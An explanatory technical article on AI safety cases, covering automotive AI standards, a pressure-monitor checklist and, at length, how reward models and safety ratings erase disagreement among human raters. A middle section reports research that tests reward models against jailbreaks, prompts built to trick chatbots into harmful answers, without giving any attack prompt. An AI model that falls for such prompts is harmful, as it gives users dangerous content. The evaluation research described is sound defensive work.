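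For cars, the relevant document is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800. According to its introduction, AI in vehicles is too varied and changes too fast for detailed requirements on the product or the development process, so the document mainly gives principles for a safety argument that each project writes for itself. It has subclauses on managing uncertainty and on choosing metrics and thresholds, under which a developer could reasonably set a requirement such as "the forecast must include both orders while both are feasible". Hazard analysis is outside its scope and is part of the safety engineering of the whole vehicle, so the people who do that analysis need to tell the AI developers which alternatives are dangerous.

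ISO and IEC are also preparing TS 22440, which is to set requirements for AI in safety functions. The first part will cover risk factors, methods and architectures, among other topics, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a summary by the German standards body DIN. The third part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, contains examples of application and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on April 11, 2026. A worked example of one input with two valid outputs would fit well there.

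An assessor can check whether the applicable guidance requires the developer to look for inputs with several valid outputs and to test whether the model finds each of those outputs. If either requirement is missing, the safety case needs to add it. This check works for any guidance document, including the machine-learning guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA and AMLAS, a University of York method for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe.

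### A checklist for the pressure monitor

A safety case should link each claim about the model to evidence that could have shown that claim to be false. The table does this for the pressure monitor, using the same probabilities as before. The calibration figures assume 20,000 independent readings that the developer kept out of training.

| Claim | Evidence to ask for | What it should show here |
|---|---|---|
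| The developer has looked for inputs with several valid outputs | Hazard analysis, list of unrecorded states, tests on the data | The sensor does not detect a stuck valve, so one reading can mean 0.30 or 0.90 |
| The training data contain every known branch | Number of independent records for each branch, and a list of deleted outliers | Several separate stuck-valve incidents, with no high pressures deleted as errors |
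| The model finds every branch reliably | Branches and weights from every training run | Centres near 0.30 and 0.90 in all runs |
| The probabilities are right | Calibration at the ambiguous readings, and an independent estimate from maintenance records | About 12 to 29 high pressures in 1,000 ambiguous readings, and 0.001/0.05 = 0.02 |
| The failure probability includes every branch | Calculation from the full distribution | 2% at an ambiguous reading and 1 in 1,000 overall, not the single bell curve's 2 in 100 million |
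| The monitor warns of a stuck valve | Simulator and rig trials over the full range of conditions | No misses in 299 varied trials, so at most 1% overlooked |
| No later software averages the branches | Trace of one prediction from the model to the display and the shutdown logic | The display shows both pressures with their probabilities, never just 0.312 |
| The decision takes account of the consequences | Agreed costs and a closed-loop test of the shutdown | The process stops when the probability of high pressure exceeds 0.5% |
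| The evidence still applies in operation | Inspection records, checks for unfamiliar inputs, and a rule for repeating the tests | Stuck valves remain at about 1 reading in 1,000, and a higher rate leads to recalibration |

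## When human judgements disagree: safety ratings and reward models

A pressure vessel has one true pressure, even when the sensors can't determine it. But some networks learn from people's judgements, such as how harmful a chatbot's answer is, and people can disagree about that without anyone being wrong.

Suppose ten raters score the harm of two answers, one divisive and one mild, from 0 to 10. Eight raters give the divisive answer a 0 and two give it a 10. All ten give the mild answer a 3.

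| Summary of the ratings | Divisive answer | Mild answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean harm | 2 | 3 |
| Median harm | 0 | 3 |
| Raters who consider it the safer of the two | 8 | 2 |
| Raters who score its harm at 8 or more | 2 | 0 |

A network trained on these scores with squared error learns the means, so it gives the divisive answer a harm score of 2, which no rater chose, and ranks it as safer. Using the median or a majority vote gives the same ranking. But the two raters who scored the divisive answer 10 might be the only ones who recognised a slang name for a drug, or the only members of a group that the answer insults.

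### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A *reward model* is a network that gives an AI system's answer one score. Developers train it on human judgements, then use it to assess a chatbot or to train one by rewarding answers with high scores. Training a chatbot this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The raters usually see two answers and choose the better one, and the Bradley–Terry model relates their choices to the scores r:

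$$P(a\text{ preferred to }b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}.$$

Eight of the ten raters prefer the divisive answer, so its score ends up ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, above the mild answer's. The difference would be the same if the other two had rated its harm 4 instead of 10. Comparisons therefore lose information about severity that even the mean keeps.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects the raters' choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. Hidden context plays the same role as the unknown gear in the engine example. They prove that, when there is hidden context, ordinary training ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a score from a voting rule that here equals the average probability that an answer wins a comparison.

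The reason is that training stops when the slope of the loss is zero for every score. Leaving out a small regularization term, this requires

$$\sum_{c\neq a}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_c)}}=\sum_{c\neq a}p(a,c),$$

where p(a,c) is the proportion of raters who prefer a to c. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for answer a, and the right side is the actual number. An answer with more wins therefore gets a higher score. The proof assumes that raters compare all pairs equally often and that the network can give any answer any score.

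A Borda count depends on which other answers are in the data. Suppose the developer adds k answers that all ten raters would score 5 for harm. The divisive answer then has 0.8(k + 1) wins and the mild answer has 0.2 + k. The divisive answer ranks higher when k = 2, but the mild answer ranks higher when k = 4, even though no rater has changed their mind about either.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that, apart from a few unusual distributions, the ranking does agree with people's average opinion if hidden context spreads opinions about every answer in the same way. That condition fails here, because the harm scores have a standard deviation of 4 for the divisive answer and 0 for the mild one. No method can always recover the ranking by average opinion from comparisons alone, however many there are.

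### Distributional preference learning and jailbreaks

Siththaranjan and colleagues' alternative, *distributional preference learning* (DPL), estimates a distribution of scores for each answer. One version returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. When a rater prefers a to b, its loss is

$$-\ln\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right).$$

The other version returns a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores, so it can represent two groups of raters as two peaks. Both versions learn from ordinary comparisons and don't need labels identifying who made them.

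The researchers tested DPL on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. In half of the training comparisons, raters had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the other half the more harmless one. The combined data did not show which criterion the rater had used. The researchers then collected a safe and a harmful answer to each jailbreak and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful one higher. The risk-averse versions ranked answers by the 1st percentile of each answer's score distribution instead of the mean.

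| Reward model | Training comparisons | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, mean and deviation | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, risk-averse | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, several scores | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
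| The same, risk-averse | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the risk-averse rule, which needs a distribution. Estimating a distribution did not help by itself, since both versions of DPL did worse than the single score when they ranked answers by the mean. The experiment tested only how the reward models ranked answers, and the researchers did not train a chatbot with them.

If a developer has recorded which question each rater answered, it is simpler to train two reward models and choose how to combine their scores. DPL is more useful when nobody has recorded this, for instance because raters interpreted the same instructions differently. It can also reveal that such information is missing. The answers being rated explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness, but only 53% for the combined data.

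### How much raters disagree

In that experiment, the researchers knew where the disagreement came from. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) measured how much people disagree when they answer the same safety questions. They recruited 123 people in the United States to rate 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Each rater answered 16 questions, and a single "yes" counted as an unsafe rating. Just over 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

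The raters' majority vote differed from a safety expert's label in 34% of the conversations. In 30% of the conversations, the expert considered the conversation unsafe and the majority considered it safe. The expert may still be wrong, even though five other experts checked each label. But training a network on the majority vote would teach it to treat that 30% as safe.

Most projects use only three to five raters per conversation. If a fifth of people consider an answer harmful, there is a 33% chance that none of five raters will, and it takes 14 raters to have a 95% chance of including at least one who does. More raters also make an average more reliable. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) estimates that audio ratings need three or four raters for moderate reliability, and that good agreement takes nine times as much annotation. But even a reliable average does not show that people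 are split into two groups.

Experts disagree too. *A Probabilistic U-Net for Segmentation of Ambiguous Images* (Kohl, Romera-Paredes and colleagues, 2018) used lung scans that four radiologists had each checked for abnormal tissue, outlining any they found. In some images, up to three of the four had outlined nothing. Suppose two radiologists outline the same 100 pixels and two leave the image blank. A network that predicts each pixel separately gives each of the 100 a 50% probability of being abnormal. Sampling the pixels independently then produces a speckled patch of about 50 pixels that no radiologist would draw.

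Kohl and colleagues combined an image network with a conditional variational autoencoder, so that each random sample is a complete outline. With 4, 8 or 16 samples, the model's outlines matched the radiologists' better than those from ensembles or multiple-hypothesis networks. A patient's tissue is either abnormal or not, though, so outlines that differ can't all be correct. Several samples can show a doctor that another test is needed, but they don't show which radiologist is right.

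### Newer distributional reward models

A later paper, *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), tested whether reward models can recognise answers that divide people. It examined two collections of chatbot answers in which several people rated each comparison. The raters' preferences diverged in 39% of comparisons in one collection and 24% in the other. The researchers measured how often a model assigned more disagreement to a strongly disputed comparison than to one with high agreement. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Single-score models scored 40–49%, and the best distributional models scored 62% and 65%. The distributional models are an improvement, but they are still too unreliable to replace asking several people.

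They found the same weakness in language models used as judges. One judge picked a winner in 74% of the comparisons where human raters disagreed and in 73% of those where they agreed. The researchers also looked at the 50 most divisive prompts in a public benchmark. For 21 of them, people could reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot should comply or refuse, and the benchmark's judge always preferred the answer that complied. A chatbot with a cautious policy would therefore lose points for refusals that some people could reasonably prefer.

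Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, replaced the single score with a small diffusion model that can return several peaks. They had found that 28% of answers in one of the two collections had helpfulness ratings in separate clusters. Some clusters like these occur by chance when there are few raters. For example, if four people each choose 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, there is about a 5% chance that some choose 1, others choose 3 and nobody chooses 2. Raters agreed much more about harmlessness, with fully consistent ratings for 87% of examples in the other collection.

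The model returned several peaks for 63% of answers that had both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of answers whose ratings differed by at most one point, so an assessor could not treat several peaks as proof of disagreement. The distributions were most useful for identifying cases to leave undecided. When the model set aside the 30% of cases where it was least certain, its accuracy on the rest rose by 4.6 to 7.3 percentage points on one benchmark. Ranking every answer by its mean minus 0.4 standard deviations improved the results by less than 0.4 points.

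A distribution learned only from comparisons also has no fixed scale. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a model with one bell curve per answer, doubling every mean and standard deviation or adding a constant to every mean leaves all predicted choices unchanged. Neither change affects a risk-averse ranking, but either can change which answers are blocked by a rule such as "block answers with a 10% chance of harm above 8", so the rule has no definite meaning.

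Their remedy is to add labels that show whether each answer exceeds two fixed thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of exceeding them, and z₁ and z₂ are the corresponding values of Φ⁻¹(q), then

$$\sigma=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad \mu=\tau_1+\sigma z_1.$$

This works only if the opinions follow a bell curve. For the divisive answer, 20% of raters fall above each of the harm thresholds, 1 and 5, so z₁ and z₂ are equal and the formula divides by zero. In their experiments, Fang and colleagues took the labels from other reward models and language-model judges, which don't measure human disagreement directly.

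### Disagreement or error

Not every minority rating is a valid opinion. Suppose all ten raters prefer the divisive answer, but each picks the other answer 20% of the time through inattention. The expected result is again eight votes to two. In this case the majority is right, and a model that preserves the disagreement is reproducing the raters' errors.

A developer can test this by asking the same people again. If the two dissenters made a mistake, each has an 80% chance of switching to the majority's choice. If they hold a different opinion, they will mostly repeat their first choice. The second session has to be late enough that people don't repeat their earlier answers from memory.

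Slips at this rate seem realistic. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Where the original preference had been slight, only 17 of 29 choices were the same. Raters with a 20% error rate would agree with themselves 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two such raters with identical opinions would disagree with each other 32% of the time.

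Other studies found inconsistent raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a rater who scored the same neutral answer about a celebrity 87 once and 54 another time. Some raters may have no settled opinion until someone asks. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), people's ratings of images correlated at 0.79 with their own ratings five months later and at 0.67 with other people's. The disagreement between people was therefore partly noise and partly a stable difference.

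Someone who misunderstands the instructions may do so every time, so a consistent rating is not necessarily valid. Asking raters for their reasons helps to find such errors. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four people judged whether one sentence followed from another, explained their labels, and later reviewed their own and each other's explanations. Each item had an average of 1.50 labels that the people who gave them still accepted, and 1.28 that the other raters accepted. The review exposed many errors, but some items still had more than one accepted label.

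Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used these data to separate several sources of disagreement. The variance was 0.55 between items, 0.09 between raters and 0.05 between sessions. They interpret variance that is mostly between items as a sign of one shared truth that is sometimes hard to see. Items with two sound readings could produce the same pattern, though, so the developer should still read the most disputed items.

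Comparing groups of raters can provide further evidence. If the two people who see serious harm belong to the group that the answer insults, and other members of that group agree with them, their ratings are probably not slips. It also matters whose harm the raters have in mind, so *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which studies generated images, asks raters separately how harmful an image is to them and how harmful it might be to others.

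Clearer instructions can remove some disagreement. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) wrote long definitions of harassment, hate speech and nonviolent crime for Cisco, which sells AI security products. Compared with one-paragraph definitions, these reduced disagreement between AI models by a factor of up to 57. When three human raters used the long definitions to rate conversations for nonviolent crime, they still disagreed on 30% of them, compared with 8% for three AI models. Some of the humans had wrongly filed a conversation under a related category instead of applying the definition they were given.

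However, agreement shows only that the labellers apply the definition in the same way. If the definition exempts the kind of insult that two raters found harmful, the labellers will all agree that it is exempt. The people who wrote the definition have then resolved the disagreement instead, and the developer should record how they did so.

Deleting disputed examples can bias a safety assessment. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harm to disabled people, a fifth rater resolved the cases on which others disagreed. This rater judged 57 of 143 disputed cases (40%) harmful, whereas 17.5% of the undisputed cases were rated harmful. Dropping the disputed cases would have made the chatbots look safer than they were.

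### For and against a single score

A chatbot has to give one answer, so someone must combine the raters' opinions. Averaging reduces the effect of careless ratings, but blocking any answer that even one rater considers harmful magnifies it. If ten raters each independently mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one 5% of the time, this policy would block about 40% of harmless answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

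There is also a theoretical case for averaging. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) states that, under certain conditions, the best single policy for people with different preferences is the one that maximises their average reward. But finding this policy may require knowing which kind of person made each judgement, which developers often don't record. Ordinary comparisons also don't reliably produce the average, as the Borda result shows.

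The main objection to averaging is that it lets small benefits to many people outweigh serious harm to a few. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-advice chatbot. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer not to read about a grant for poorer students. Training on users' choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly improves its answers for most users but deprives others of information they need to afford college.

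*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a small set of reward functions that together reproduce the split in people's choices, without first sorting raters into groups. It accepts that a single score may be adequate for safety, where people might be expected to agree. The high agreement on harmlessness that Wang and colleagues found supports this, but the DICES conversations do not, and difficult prompts like theirs matter most in a safety assessment.

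*Hidden Consensus* (2026) notes that even methods designed for diverse preferences can end up selecting one acceptable answer and discarding the rest. This may be unavoidable when producing a single reply, but the training data can still preserve the disagreement. A developer can keep the individual ratings and apply an explicit rule at the end, such as blocking an answer if more than 10% of raters score its harm at 8 or above and confirm that score when asked again. This rule would block the divisive answer if its two critics confirmed their ratings, and allow it if they had rated it by mistake. To apply the rule, the developer needs each rating, an anonymous rater ID and the exact question, and can't recover any of these from a stored mean of 2.
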